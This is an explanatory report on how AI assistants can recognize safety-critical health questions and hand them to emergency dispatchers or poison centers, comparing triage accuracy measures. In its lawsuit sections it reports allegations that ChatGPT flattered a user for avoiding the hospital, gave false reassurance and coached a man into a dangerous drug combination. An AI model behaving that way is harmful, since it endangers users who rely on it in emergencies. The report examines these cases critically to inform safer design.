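# Detecting safety-critical questions and handing them from AI assistants to authoritative help

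## What makes a question safety-critical, and what an assistant can do with it

People sometimes turn to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude when they or someone else may be in danger. They may have chest pain, be thinking about suicide, or have a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. A safety-critical query is a message whose handling could affect whether someone dies or comes to serious harm within hours or days. Emergency dispatchers, poison centers and crisis lines have taken such questions by telephone for decades, and an assistant can pass the person on to them. Handover means directing the person to a human service or to a fixed text vetted by experts, either instead of a generated answer or alongside one. An assistant can fail to recognize a safety-critical query, or recognize it and respond badly.

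### Two people who asked an AI first

Rutgers Health describes a case that followed the sequence a handover aims for. A 32-year-old pregnant woman who had taken her husband's antidepressant by mistake asked an AI platform what to do. It gave her the number of the Poison Help line, which connects US callers to a poison center, and offered no diagnosis or treatment advice. Within minutes she was talking to specialists in New Jersey, who went through the medicine, her stage of pregnancy and other details before deciding on the next step. "A poisoning isn't a trivia question with a single answer," said Diane Calello, the center's medical director. Her colleague Bruce Ruck added that the most important fact sometimes comes out only in conversation. The center has an interest in publicizing such cases, and the account leaves out how the woman fared.

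Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor living in Florida, had nearly the opposite experience, if his lawsuit is right. In July 2026 he sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The account below comes from his lawyers' allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

In June 2025 Winters began to have dizzy spells. On June 8 one forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon, and the emergency crew that came told him his condition appeared stable. At home he turned to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. It told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and approved of his staying in a recliner. Two days later he was on the floor and could not stand. He sent a photograph showing how far away the chair was, and ChatGPT told him how to scoot over to it. When he wrote that people at his church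 thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, the reply called his choice "incredibly brave." Another reply said it would take eight to ten more episodes to indicate a serious condition. In July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him it was "not something dangerous." Within a day he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots blocking vessels in both lungs. His doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement and thought smaller ones might have caused the earlier dizziness.

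OpenAI disputes this account. In a Reuters story carried by ARY News as *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He also said that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Winters argues that the chatbot had crossed from giving information into practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

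According to the complaint, trained people examined Winters on June 8 and did not find an emergency either, which weakens his case. But they saw him only once, while ChatGPT had more than five weeks of messages about dizziness, then crawling, then long immobility, then a sore groin. Each message alone might not look like an emergency, and a filter that checks messages one at a time for alarming words would find little in the last one. The lawyers also say that in October 2024 ChatGPT answered a question about a numb thigh with advice on when to seek care and a reminder to consult a professional, but that such reminders became rarer and then stopped as the conversations grew longer and more personal.

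### How many people ask

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Health care made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages at the start of the year, by OpenAI's count in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Many of those messages were about paperwork, including 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance.

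The person typing is often not the patient. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's health care, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). The number of people is smaller, since one person can send several messages.

Independent polls find less use of AI for health information than OpenAI's own surveys do. KFF, a US health policy research organization, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, and that 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health answers (KFF, 2026). An earlier KFF poll, reported in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), put use over the past year at 32%. OpenAI's survey, as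 reported by Healthcare Dive, found that three in five US adults had used AI for health questions within three months, with 55% saying they used it to check or explore symptoms. Differences in question wording may explain part of the gap, but KFF's figure is safer to rely on because KFF has no product to promote. Chatbots have not displaced clinicians. In a Pew survey cited by PBS, about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, and about 85% got it from health care providers.

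None of these figures measures how many queries are safety-critical. How rare such queries are among questions about lab results and insurance claims matters a great deal for any detector, and so does where they appear. When OpenAI tested a separate health area inside ChatGPT, people with access to it still had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in the product. A safeguard that works only in the health area would miss most of these conversations.

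### How a language model produces an answer

The assistants run on language models, programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a message, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further to make the kinds of answers people rate highly more likely, and many current systems write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before they reply. None of this guarantees that the model has the facts the answer depends on. When a fact is missing, the most likely continuation is often still a well-formed sentence, in the same assured tone as one based on solid knowledge. The people who wrote most medical text had the facts in front of them, and the model learned their tone along with their content.

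The missing fact may be about the world, such as how long a drug stays in the blood, and a bigger model or a web search can often supply it. Or it may be about the person asking, such as how many weeks pregnant she is, which no training text contains. Developers can train a model to ask for such facts, and OpenAI says it is improving its models at this. Sometimes the user doesn't know the fact either. Winters could not have told an assistant about the clots in his lungs, which imaging at the hospital revealed.

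One conversation with a good outcome isn't enough to show that the platform recognized it could not make the assessment. Calello credited it with doing so, and perhaps it did, but a model trained to attach the Poison Help number to every message about a wrong pill would have produced the same reply.

### Three reasons not to simply answer

A direct answer can be the wrong response because the request could enable harm, the model does not know the answer, or the person may be in danger now. Safety discussions often conflate these reasons, but they are distinct in simple cases.

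Suppose someone asks which poison a coroner is least likely to detect. The concern is what they might do with the answer. The model may well be able to answer correctly, and the person asking is not in danger.

Suppose someone asks who ran the pharmacy in a small Kansas town in 1931. Any name the model produces is probably invented, but the worst result is an error in a family history.

Finally, someone with a toothache asks for the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and mentions having taken most of a bottle since yesterday but feeling fine. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams a day. This figure appears in thousands of documents, and the model will give it confidently and correctly. The person still needs to phone a poison center immediately, because an acetaminophen overdose can destroy the liver while the person feels well.

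Ordinary safeguards are least able to catch the toothache case. A filter for harmful requests checks how the answer could be misused, and a dosage limit printed on every box looks harmless. Abstention, where a model declines to answer because its confidence is low, would not help this person either, because the model's confidence here is high. A safeguard for this case has to check the asker's condition, which may appear only in a subordinate clause.

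In real cases the reasons can coincide. The parents of a man named Sam, who died of an accidental overdose in 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him into taking a dangerous combination of substances. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* that ChatGPT had given him false information, ignored the growing risk and "did not actively encourage him to seek help." If she is right, all three reasons applied, and a bare refusal would have dealt with only some of them, because it would have withheld the bad advice without encouraging him to get help. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the exchanges involved a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

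Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a later suit, in which two parents claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. A request for a tapering schedule is innocent, and neurologists routinely write such schedules, but they know the patient's history and can step in if the seizures return.

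### Five things an assistant can do

Take one message: "I took my blood pressure pill twice this morning. Is that bad?"

The assistant can answer, and it might explain only that a single extra dose often causes nothing worse than some lightheadedness. That would be fine for many pills and many people but could be badly wrong for others, and the assistant can't tell from the message which pill this is.

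An assistant can ask a question, which makes sense when the person can supply a missing fact, such as the name of the pill, the dose, or whether they feel faint now. But asking takes time, and someone who is about to pass out may never reply. Emergency dispatchers deal with this by asking questions in a fixed order, with those about immediate danger near the start.

An assistant can both answer and refer, giving the general information together with the poison center's number. However, the answer can draw attention away from the referral. Tech Justice Law alleges that when Winters asked in June 2025 whether his dizziness might mean Parkinson's disease, the reply mentioned a neurologist in passing and then gave its own clinical analysis. A later reply listed medicines that could help "with a skilled provider," and then suggested that he would most likely recover without any.

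An assistant can refer the person to help without answering the question, as the platform did with the pregnant woman. This avoids giving a wrong answer but gives up the chance to help within seconds, and it works only if the person is able and willing to contact the service. KFF found that among people who used AI for health information, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. Telling these people to see their doctor is of little help. The Poison Help line is a much better referral because it is free and open around the clock.

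The assistant can also refuse, which means declining because an answer could cause harm, whether or not the model knows the answer. Refusal may be enough for the question about the coroner, but of the five options it gives the least help to someone in danger. Oddly, Winters's lawyers want something close to it. They ask the court to order that conversations end automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, and that refusals be hard-coded for questions about diagnosis and treatment. Their demands include safety warnings but no referral to emergency services. Presumably they would expect a closing notice with a number to call, but the order as they word it would allow the chat to end without one.

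### Counting the errors

Nurses, dispatchers and poison specialists use the word "triage" for sorting cases by urgency. The result is a disposition, the recommended next step, such as caring for the patient at home, seeing a doctor within two days, or going to the emergency department now. Researchers measure how well a method sorts cases by comparing its results with the truth, or with the best available judgment of it. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 messages are true emergencies.

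| | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 18 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the method flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The other two emergencies are under-triaged, meaning they get too low a priority, so the under-triage rate is 10%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the method leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%.

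Over-triage means giving a case a higher priority than it needs, and its rate depends on the denominator. The 49 false alarms are 5% of the non-emergencies and 73% of the 67 flagged messages. Both figures are correct, but a reader who confuses them could judge the same method excellent or useless.

Triage error rates are also easy to misread because real triage has more than two levels. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergency cases and over-triaged 64.8% of nonurgent ones. The over-triage figure includes less serious errors than sending someone to the emergency department. In one case, ChatGPT Health advised a patient with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when care at home would have been enough.

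OpenAI's own figures are very different. Asked about the Winters lawsuit in July 2026, Ashley Alexander, the company's head of health products, told reporters that its latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoided unnecessary escalation 99% of the time, Fierce Healthcare reported. This amounts to a claim of about 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations of newer models, so they do not directly contradict the published test, and much depends on how hard the cases were. OpenAI objected to that test because the researchers judged a single response to each written case, whereas people are meant to give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions. That objection to the method is reasonable, but it assumes that a person in respiratory failure would continue the conversation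 after reading that it is enough to see a doctor in the next day or two.

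## How emergency dispatchers question callers and rank calls

Most of an emergency dispatcher's job is asking the kind of follow-up questions that OpenAI wanted testers to allow for. A dispatcher can't see the patient, often has only a frightened relative's account, and must decide within a minute or two whom to send and how fast. Many ambulance services therefore give their dispatchers a protocol, a fixed script of questions with rules that turn the answers into a recommended next step. The most common is the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS). Together with a companion system for fires, it runs in more than 3,500 communications centers in 46 countries, according to *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (Levy, Crowe and colleagues, 2024).

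### A call about chest pain

Every Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) call opens with the same questions, according to *Medical Priority Dispatch System Emergency Medical Dispatch Protocol Field Responder Orientation*, a set of training slides from Warren County, Ohio. If a woman calls about her husband's chest pain, the dispatcher first asks for the address of the emergency and the number she is calling from, so that a crew can still find them if the line goes dead. The dispatcher then says, "Okay, tell me exactly what happened," and asks how old he is, whether he is awake, and whether he is breathing.

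The husband is 58, awake and breathing, so the dispatcher has to pick one of about thirty complaint protocols, each for a problem such as falls, seizures or chest pain. If he were neither awake nor breathing, the dispatcher would go to the resuscitation instructions instead.

Chest pain is the obvious choice here, but many calls are harder to match to a protocol. Brett Patterson, who advises dispatchers on choosing protocols for the academy that maintains MPDS, gives the example of a man who says his wife just fell in the kitchen. There is a protocol for falls, but when the dispatcher asks again what exactly happened, the man says he heard her go down while she was doing the dishes, and that she isn't responding. A fall from standing height rarely knocks anyone out, so her heart has most likely stopped. A dispatcher who reacted to the word "fell", which Patterson calls the "trigger finger"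 approach, would be following the wrong protocol. The written rules put danger at the scene first, then how an injury happened, then the main symptom, but Patterson insists that a person has to interpret the caller's account before applying them. Even the reviewers who grade calls afterwards sometimes disagree about which protocol was right.

The dispatcher next asks the key questions. Fraizer explains in *Completely Alert?* that in most protocols these include whether the patient is completely alert, meaning that he responds appropriately, and whether he is breathing normally. These two questions refine the opening answers, which established only that he was awake and breathing. ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), the current policy of an ambulance regulator in inland California, lists the possible results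 for chest pain, which show what else the dispatcher needs to know.

| Level | Findings that put a chest pain call there |
|---|---|
| Delta | Not alert; difficulty speaking between breaths; changing color; clammy |
| Charlie | Abnormal breathing; past heart attack or angina; cocaine; breathing normally, over 35 |
| Alpha | Breathing normally, under 35 |

The wife says that his skin is cold and wet, so the call becomes 10-D-4, which means protocol 10, level Delta, fourth finding. If his skin had been dry and he had been breathing easily, with no heart trouble and no cocaine use, his age alone would have made the call level Charlie.

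MPDS has six levels. Warren County describes Echo, the highest, as extreme breathing problems, Delta as an imminent threat to life, Charlie as urgent, Bravo as injuries that need treatment, and Alpha as non-urgent. Omega, the lowest, covers problems that may not need an ambulance.

Each ambulance agency decides which crew to send for each code and whether the crew uses lights and siren. ICEMA, for example, assigns a paramedic-level response to every chest pain code, even Alpha, but a basic one to the Alpha code for abdominal pain. Local agencies may not change the codes themselves. Clawson and Dernocoeur (2001), in *Determinant Codes Versus Response*, compare the codes to the diagnostic groups on a hospital bill, which are the same everywhere although each hospital sets its own prices. A dispatcher may send more help than the agency has assigned, but may send less only if the patient has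 improved.

While the crew travels, the dispatcher reads out any instructions that apply, and then either ends the call with a standard closing or stays on the line.

### Leaving more to the dispatcher

In 1989 King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided to write its own guidelines instead of buying a protocol. Its system, called criteria-based dispatch, was later adopted by services in Sweden, Norway and Israel, according to King County's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program*. Dispatchers must ask the opening questions, but after that they can ask whatever helps them find a criterion, which is a sign or symptom that determines the level of response.

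King County Emergency Medical Services' manual *Criteria Based Dispatch* (2004) has up to four lists of criteria for each complaint. One is for sending paramedics, two are for sending a basic crew (with or without lights and siren), and the last is for transferring the caller to a nurse line without sending a crew. The dispatcher starts with the most serious list, and a single match decides the response. A 55-year-old with pain in the upper abdomen gets paramedics because the cause may be a heart attack, while a 45-year-old with ordinary stomach pain is transferred to the nurse line. The manual prints suggested questions beside the lists, but if the caller mentions a criterion without being asked, "dispatch should be immediate."

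This freedom makes most sense with experienced staff. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* (Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues, 2020) describes Geneva's system, in which nurses and paramedics with at least five years in the field answer the calls. They choose from 53 symptoms, only 11 of which had their own protocol at the time. For the rest, they set the priority from their knowledge of a hospital triage scale. The MPDS call-takers in south-west England, by contrast, have no clinical training, according to *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*. One call-taker interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* valued the script because it gave callers "a level playing field," whoever answered.

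The two methods are more similar than they seem. MPDS relies on human judgment to choose the complaint, and criteria-based dispatch starts with compulsory questions about consciousness and breathing, which are the most important questions in either system.

### Conscious? Breathing normally?

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the person will usually die within minutes unless someone starts chest compressions. Few callers can reliably check a pulse, so the dispatcher asks whether the person is conscious and whether they are breathing normally, which anyone can observe. If both answers are no, the dispatcher treats the case as an arrest and talks the caller through compressions.

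Dispatchers were slower to recognize cardiac arrests when they followed up on the caller's own account of the problem before asking these questions, according to *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a research review. Another common reason they missed arrests was that they never asked about breathing.

Asking whether the patient is breathing normally doesn't always help. After the heart stops, many people go on gasping, sometimes for several minutes. This is called agonal breathing, and it does not keep them alive. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024), a review of 62 studies, reports that it occurs in 30% to 60% of arrests. Callers described it as gasping, snoring or weak breathing, and both callers and dispatchers often mistook it for normal breathing. The studies mentioned it more than any other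 obstacle to recognising cardiac arrest. Patients who gasp are more likely to survive than those who don't, so the question tends to miss the people who have the most to gain from it.

Agonal breathing can make dispatchers much less likely to give resuscitation instructions. In a study cited in *Telephone-assisted CPR* (Maier, Luger and Baubin, 2016), dispatchers gave them in over 92% of arrests where the patient wasn't breathing, but in only 23% of those with agonal breathing.

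*Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* describes a call in which a dispatcher questioned the caller carefully but still made a mistake. The caller said a man was breathing but not reacting. The dispatcher asked the caller to check whether the man's chest was moving, and the caller said it was. When the dispatcher asked whether it was moving properly, the caller answered, "I would think so," and the dispatcher abandoned the cardiac arrest script.

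Watkins, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, listened to recordings from an English service that used MPDS. Call handlers recognized 134 of 184 arrests, or 72.8%. In 79.8% of arrests, the caller described someone who was unconscious with absent, noisy or ineffective breathing, which the protocol says should always count as an arrest. Following the script exactly might therefore have raised recognition by about 7 percentage points, though that difference is within the margin of error. In the remaining fifth of arrests, that description never came up. The odds of recognition were about 70% lower if the caller said that the patient was breathing, and 60% lower if the patient was a woman.

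One remedy would be to drop the breathing question and start compressions on anyone unconscious. Researchers applied this rule retrospectively to 679 calls from a large American county in which the dispatcher had classed the patient as unconscious. Of these patients, 135 were in cardiac arrest. Using both questions, dispatchers identified 121 of them and wrongly treated 164 other people as being in arrest. Asking only about consciousness would have identified all 135 and saved a median of 14 seconds, but it would have raised the number of false alarms from 164 to 544.

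A one-question test would have caught all 135 but missed another 37 people in cardiac arrest, because dispatchers had recorded them as conscious at the start. In the research they reviewed, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found no other study of the idea and no service that had tested it on live calls.

Improving how dispatchers ask about breathing looks more promising. In one service, recognition rose from 72% to 81% after dispatchers began having callers count breaths aloud and hold the phone to the patient's mouth. In Denmark, it rose from 82% to 93% after dispatchers were trained to use their existing protocol on every call. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. The only randomized trial in the review tested machine-learning alerts in Copenhagen, not a way of questioning callers.

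Under King County's manual, if a caller is unsure whether the patient is breathing normally, the dispatcher asks them to take the phone to the patient and watch the chest. If the caller is still unsure, or describes the breathing as anything other than normal, the dispatcher must treat it as not normal.

### Help before the ambulance arrives

It is acceptable for dispatchers to err in this direction because unnecessary chest compressions seldom do serious harm. Maier and colleagues describe 313 people who received compressions but were not in cardiac arrest. About 12% had some discomfort afterwards and 2% had a fracture, such as a broken rib. There were no reports of organ injuries or deaths.

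Dispatchers read scripted first-aid steps, called pre-arrival instructions, to callers while the ambulance is on its way. The best-known instructions are for chest compressions, and others cover choking and childbirth. Doctors approve the wording in advance so that dispatchers don't have to compose medical advice under pressure.

The evidence that telephone instructions save lives is good but not conclusive, because neither of the following comparisons was randomized. After a South Korean city introduced the instructions, survival from cardiac arrest rose from 7.1% to 9.4%. In Helsinki, 43% of patients with ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can correct, survived to leave hospital when the dispatcher had given instructions, compared with 32% when the dispatcher had not.

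Three randomized trials compared dispatchers' instructions for chest compressions alone with instructions for compressions plus mouth-to-mouth breathing. No single trial was conclusive, but in the pooled results, survival was 14% with compressions alone and 12% with both, or one extra survivor for every 41 patients. Explaining mouth-to-mouth over the phone takes an extra 1.4 minutes, and untrained people do it badly. The compression-only instructions were better for most adults, but children and people who have nearly drowned still need rescue breaths.

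Bystanders do not always start compressions after a dispatcher recognizes an arrest. Maier and colleagues describe a study of 1,254 arrests in the Swiss canton of Vaud, in which dispatchers recognized 895 and offered instructions in 683. In the other recognized cases, instructions were often unnecessary because the patient was plainly dead or someone had already begun compressions. Bystanders carried out the instructions in only 364 cases, or 29% of all the arrests. Some could not move the patient, some were too distressed, and others believed that the person had died. When bystanders did follow the instructions, the first compression typically came more than two minutes into the call.

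### How often the ranking is right

Most emergency calls don't involve a cardiac arrest, but dispatchers still have to get a fast ambulance to the people who need one. In *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, Bohm and Kurland (2018) found 18 relevant studies from about five years and rated the overall quality of the evidence as low or very low. Nearly all the studies relied on old records, and they measured accuracy in such different ways that the reviewers could not pool the results.

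Some of the larger studies nevertheless had similar results. In Perth, Australia, MPDS dispatchers identified time-critical patients with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 49%. The figures for a Swiss criteria-based center were 86% and 48%. Nurses in Italy who relied on their own experience had a lower sensitivity, 78%, and a much higher specificity, 84%, but they were trying to predict a slightly different outcome, whether a doctor was needed at the scene.

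The Geneva study is stronger than most because Larribau and colleagues planned it in advance and covered five and a half years of calls. They compared the dispatchers' choice in 148,979 cases with the severity score that the crew recorded at the scene, leaving out nearly 35,000 cases without a score. Sensitivity was 87.5% and specificity 47.3%. Sensitivity was higher and specificity lower for symptoms with their own protocol than for the rest, but those symptoms were also twice as likely to be severe, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the protocols helped.

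An MPDS center and two Swiss centers that leave more to the dispatcher's judgment all caught around nine in ten serious cases, but they also sent a fast ambulance to about half of the people who didn't need one. Larribau and colleagues attribute these unnecessary fast responses largely to a rule that dispatch centers often follow: when in doubt, use lights and siren. None of these services comes near the 99% on both measures that OpenAI reports for its newest models, but the dispatchers were dealing with real callers, and ambulance crews judged the results.

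Levy and colleagues provide the largest recent data set, covering 1,715,612 responses by eight American MPDS services between January 2021 and June 2023. They counted how often the crew had to give a treatment that could not be delayed.

| Level | Share of responses with a time-critical treatment |
|---|---|
| Omega | 1.0% |
| Alpha | 1.4% |
| Bravo | 3.7% |
| Charlie | 6.7% |
| Delta | 10.2% |
| Echo | 37.7% |

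Clawson and Dernocoeur had warned that the levels describe how many people to send, with what skills and how fast, not how severe the patient's condition is. In practice, the need for urgent treatment rises with each level, but nine in ten Delta patients did not need such treatment. Some low codes were also less safe than they looked. Over a third of Alpha-level allergic reactions with a known hospital outcome were time-critical. By the thresholds that the services' medical directors chose, patients in 10 of the 49 commonly used combinations of complaint and low level could not safely be kept waiting when ambulances ran short.

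### Two meanings of under-triage

*The triage performance of emergency medical dispatch prioritisation* (2025) compares the priority call-takers assigned with the crew's triage at the scene for 242,576 ambulance responses in the Western Cape, South Africa. The call-takers use a flexible system similar to criteria-based dispatch and give each call priority 1 or priority 2.

| | Urgent at the scene | Not urgent at the scene | Total |
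|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | 29,262 | 48,324 | 77,586 |
| Priority 2 | 25,219 | 139,771 | 164,990 |
| Total | 54,481 | 188,095 | 242,576 |

The dispatchers gave priority 2 to 25,219 of the 54,481 urgent patients, so they missed 46.3% of urgent cases and their sensitivity was 53.7%. The published under-triage rate is lower, at 15.3%, because it divides the same 25,219 by all 164,990 priority 2 calls, which gives the share of low-priority calls that were really urgent.

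The first number is useful to a supervisor judging whether the priority 2 queue can safely wait another hour, and the second to someone having a heart attack who wants to know how likely the service is to recognize it. The first number can also improve without helping any urgent patient. If the service took 100,000 more trivial calls and correctly made them all priority 2, the rate would drop from 15.3% to 9.5%, but the same 25,219 people would still be waiting.

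The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. The published under-triage rate is the share of priority 2 calls that were urgent. For unresponsive patients, this was 26.6%, among the worst of any complaint, although call-takers made nearly all such calls priority 1 and missed only 1.4% of urgent cases. Pain unrelated to the heart had a lower published rate, 14.8%, but call-takers made 96.7% of those calls priority 2 and missed 92.7% of the urgent ones.

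The published over-triage rate of 62.3% is also a percentage of the priority 1 calls. Only 25.7% of the patients who were not urgent got priority 1.

Other dispatch studies use the same denominators as the Western Cape one. Geneva's under-triage rate of 6.6% is a share of the calls dispatched without lights and siren, while dispatchers missed 12.5% of severe cases. Bohm and Kurland list Perth's negative predictive value, the share of low-priority calls that were not urgent, as 0.47%. This is almost certainly the share that *were* urgent, because the other Perth figures give exactly that result.

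Rates calculated within a priority group, such as the share of top-priority calls that are not time-critical, also depend on what proportion of patients are seriously ill. That share was 94% in Perth and 69% in Geneva, although sensitivity and specificity were similar in the two cities. The main reason is that only about 3% of patients in Perth were time-critical by that study's definition, compared with 21% in Geneva.

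The gap between the Western Cape's results and Geneva's partly reflects how often each service sends a fast ambulance, so it doesn't show that Western Cape dispatchers are worse. Geneva's figures imply that about 60% of calls there got lights and siren, while 32% of those in the Western Cape got priority 1. A service that sends fewer fast ambulances will miss more urgent patients even if its dispatchers are just as good at recognizing them, and the Western Cape is hundreds of ambulances short of the national recommendation. The crews' triage is also an imperfect standard for judging dispatchers. A patient with asthma who improves after treatment at the scene may end up in a lower category, which makes a correct priority 1 look like a false alarm.

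### What the script buys, and at what price

The main benefit of a protocol is that callers get the same vital questions no matter who answers the phone. According to Maier and colleagues, call-takers correctly identified 200% more cardiac arrests after London's ambulance service introduced a version of MPDS.

Codes also help reviewers find mistakes afterwards. King County's dispatchers record the criterion that decided each response, and under the manual they may not change it after the crew reports what was wrong. Reviewers can then compare what the dispatcher knew with what the patient needed, and look for criteria that regularly lead dispatchers to send too much or too little help.

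These systems tend to treat missing information as a reason to send help urgently, which may be their most useful feature for designers of AI assistants. Many ICEMA complaint lists have a code for "unknown status," which usually brings paramedics. A code for callers whose language the dispatcher doesn't understand also brings paramedics. In the cardiac arrest protocol, uncertain breathing gets the highest level. In King County, a caller who can't supply any verifiable information usually gets a basic crew with lights and siren. An AI assistant does the opposite when it assumes the most likely interpretation and reassures the user.

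One drawback of these systems is that they send out a great many unnecessary ambulances, which are then unavailable to other patients. Driving with lights and siren also makes road accidents more likely. A fixed order of questions can leave an early error uncorrected. In England, three questions about breathing and wakefulness come before the rest of MPDS, and call-takers may not return to them, even though a patient can stop breathing during the call. Scripts also depend on what callers can tell the dispatcher. Dispatchers recognize fewer cardiac arrests when the caller is not with the patient or speaks little of the dispatcher's language, and they take longer when the caller offers a diagnosis, particularly a wrong one, instead of describing symptoms.

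A call can also lead to a response other than an ambulance. Under ICEMA's list, dispatchers send police and no ambulance to a person who is suicidal but alert and not threatening to act, though few crisis counselors would choose that as a first step. If someone has swallowed a poison but has no symptoms, the dispatcher contacts poison control.

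## How poison centers decide between home care and hospital

People often call a poison center about someone who looks well, such as a toddler who swallowed medicine ten minutes ago and has gone back to her toys. The poison specialist has to predict what the substance will do over the next several hours and decide whether the patient can stay at home, whereas emergency dispatchers rank calls mainly by what the caller can see and hear now.

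### What the specialist asks

Most people who answer poison center calls are pharmacists or nurses trained in toxicology. They ask for the exact product, the amount, the patient's age and weight, and the time since the exposure. They also ask whether the patient swallowed the substance, inhaled it or got it on the skin or in the eyes, what symptoms the patient has, and whether the exposure was an accident. Any one of these answers can change whether they recommend home care or the hospital.

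The exact product matters because two similar boxes can hold different drugs. *Acetaminophen Poisoning* (Dart, Erdman and colleagues, 2006) is a consensus guideline for US poison centers. Under it, specialists assess the acetaminophen in a cold remedy as if the patient had taken it alone, but the other ingredients may still be a reason to go to hospital. The route of exposure can matter more than the amount, since even a small splash of a caustic cleaner in the eye may need urgent treatment.

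The amount taken and the person's weight give the dose per kilogram. Age also matters. Young children seem to tolerate acetaminophen better than adults do at the same dose per kilogram, perhaps because their livers are larger relative to their bodies. Specialists tend to be more cautious with older adults because they are more fragile.

How reassuring a lack of symptoms is depends on the time since the exposure. An acetaminophen overdose may cause no symptoms at first, but it does more harm if doctors give the antidote, acetylcysteine, more than eight to ten hours later. Specialists therefore try to get the patient to hospital in time for a blood test four hours after the overdose. If nobody knows when the overdose happened, the patient should go immediately. Under the 2006 guideline, a patient who is still well more than 36 hours after a single accidental overdose needs no further checks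 for acetaminophen poisoning.

Symptoms can make a hospital visit necessary even when the reported dose is low. For example, the specialist sends someone who has taken acetaminophen to an emergency department if they keep vomiting, have pain under the right ribs or become confused.

Suspected self-harm overrides all other factors, so under the guideline the specialist sends the person to an emergency department immediately, whatever the amount taken. Dart and colleagues note that older patients are more likely than small children to harm themselves on purpose and to conceal it, so the reported dose may be false. Even if the dose really was small, the person might try again. The panel gave this rule a D, its lowest evidence grade, but national figures support it. In 2024, 7.6% of intentional exposures ended in death or a life-threatening or disabling effect, compared with 0.3% of unintentional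 ones, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. The intentional group also includes people who misused a drug without meaning to harm themselves.

### A toddler and a bottle of medicine

Suppose a father calls a poison center because his two-year-old daughter, who weighs 12 kg, drank children's liquid acetaminophen. The label lists the strength as 160 mg per 5 ml. The bottle was new and held 120 ml, and half is left, so she swallowed at most 60 ml.

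- Amount swallowed: 60 ÷ 5 × 160 = 1,920 mg
- Dose for her weight: 1,920 ÷ 12 = 160 mg per kg

The threshold for sending her to hospital is 200 mg per kg. Fox, Dalton and colleagues (2025) kept that figure from 2006 when they updated the guideline for the United States and Canada in *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure*. The girl's dose is below the threshold, so she can stay at home as long as she has no symptoms, took nothing else and drank from the bottle only this once.

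Small changes in the details would reverse the decision. If she weighed 9 kg, the same 60 ml would be 213 mg per kg, and she would need to go to hospital. She would also need to go if her father did not know how full the bottle had been, because the 2006 guideline treats an unknown amount like one above the threshold. Dispatch protocols treat missing information similarly.

The threshold for hospital referral is lower when a child has had too much acetaminophen over several days. Dart and colleagues found that nearly all reported acetaminophen deaths in children under six followed repeated overdoses rather than a single large one.

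A parent in this position should phone a poison center instead of calculating the dose alone, because getting an accurate history is harder than doing the calculation. Fox and colleagues stress the need for an accurate history, and specialists should rely on the dose only after judging the history to be accurate.

Guidelines like this one also reduce differences between centers. Before 2006, the highest acetaminophen threshold at any US center was about two-thirds above the lowest, so the same child could have gone to hospital in one state and stayed at home in another. But experts published only 17 national guidelines between 2003 and 2008, covering 107 ingredients, and most substances had none. When Dart and colleagues wrote, no one had published an experiment testing the questioning itself.

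### What the dose leaves out

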